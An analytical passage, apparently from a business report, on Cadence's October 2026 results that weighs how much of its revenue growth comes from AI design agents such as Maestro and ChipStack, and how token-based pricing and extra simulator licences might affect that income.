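On Cadence's results call of 26 October, analysts asked how much of its growth came from agentic AI rather than hardware, and whether it could match the long-term targets Synopsys had set a month earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Cadence says chip design demand is broadening beyond AI*). Cadence argued that demand was no longer tied only to building AI hardware. It pointed to makers of analog and memory chips, system companies, and newcomers such as space and finance firms that are designing their own chips.

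This helps show who buys design tools, but not how much they spend on agents. Cadence does not appear to have published a separate revenue figure for its agents or Maestro.

EconoTimes' *Cadence Raises 2026 Revenue-Growth Outlook to 21% After Revenue Rises 22%* (2026) puts quarterly revenue at $1.633 billion, up about $295 million, or 22%, from a year earlier. Recurring revenue grew by 18%, so other revenue must have grown by more than 22%. Subscriptions to agents would normally count as recurring revenue, while hardware sales would not. The agents may be growing quickly from a small base, but these figures, which are only weak evidence, don't suggest that they were the main source of Cadence's growth.

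Cadence might price Maestro the way it planned to price its ChipStack agent. *Cadence Maps Three-Layer AI Strategy with Accretive Hexagon Deal*, a short summary for investors that predates Maestro, describes a plan to charge for ChipStack by subscription plus a fee for tokens. If Maestro is priced the same way, its token efficiency will reduce Cadence's income from token fees. For example, a customer that pays $100,000 for a subscription and $50,000 for tokens would pay $110,000 in total, or 27% less, if it needed only a fifth of the tokens. Cadence could make up the difference if customers used the agents more or paid more per token.

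Charging by the token is also awkward on-premises. The customer has already paid for the computers, and an isolated site can't automatically report its use to Cadence. A fixed annual licence would be simpler.

Cadence can also earn money from agents indirectly. An engineer might run five simulations at once, while an agent might run a hundred, so the customer may need more simulator licences. Cadence might record that income as simulator sales, so even a precise figure for agent subscriptions could understate the total income from agents.
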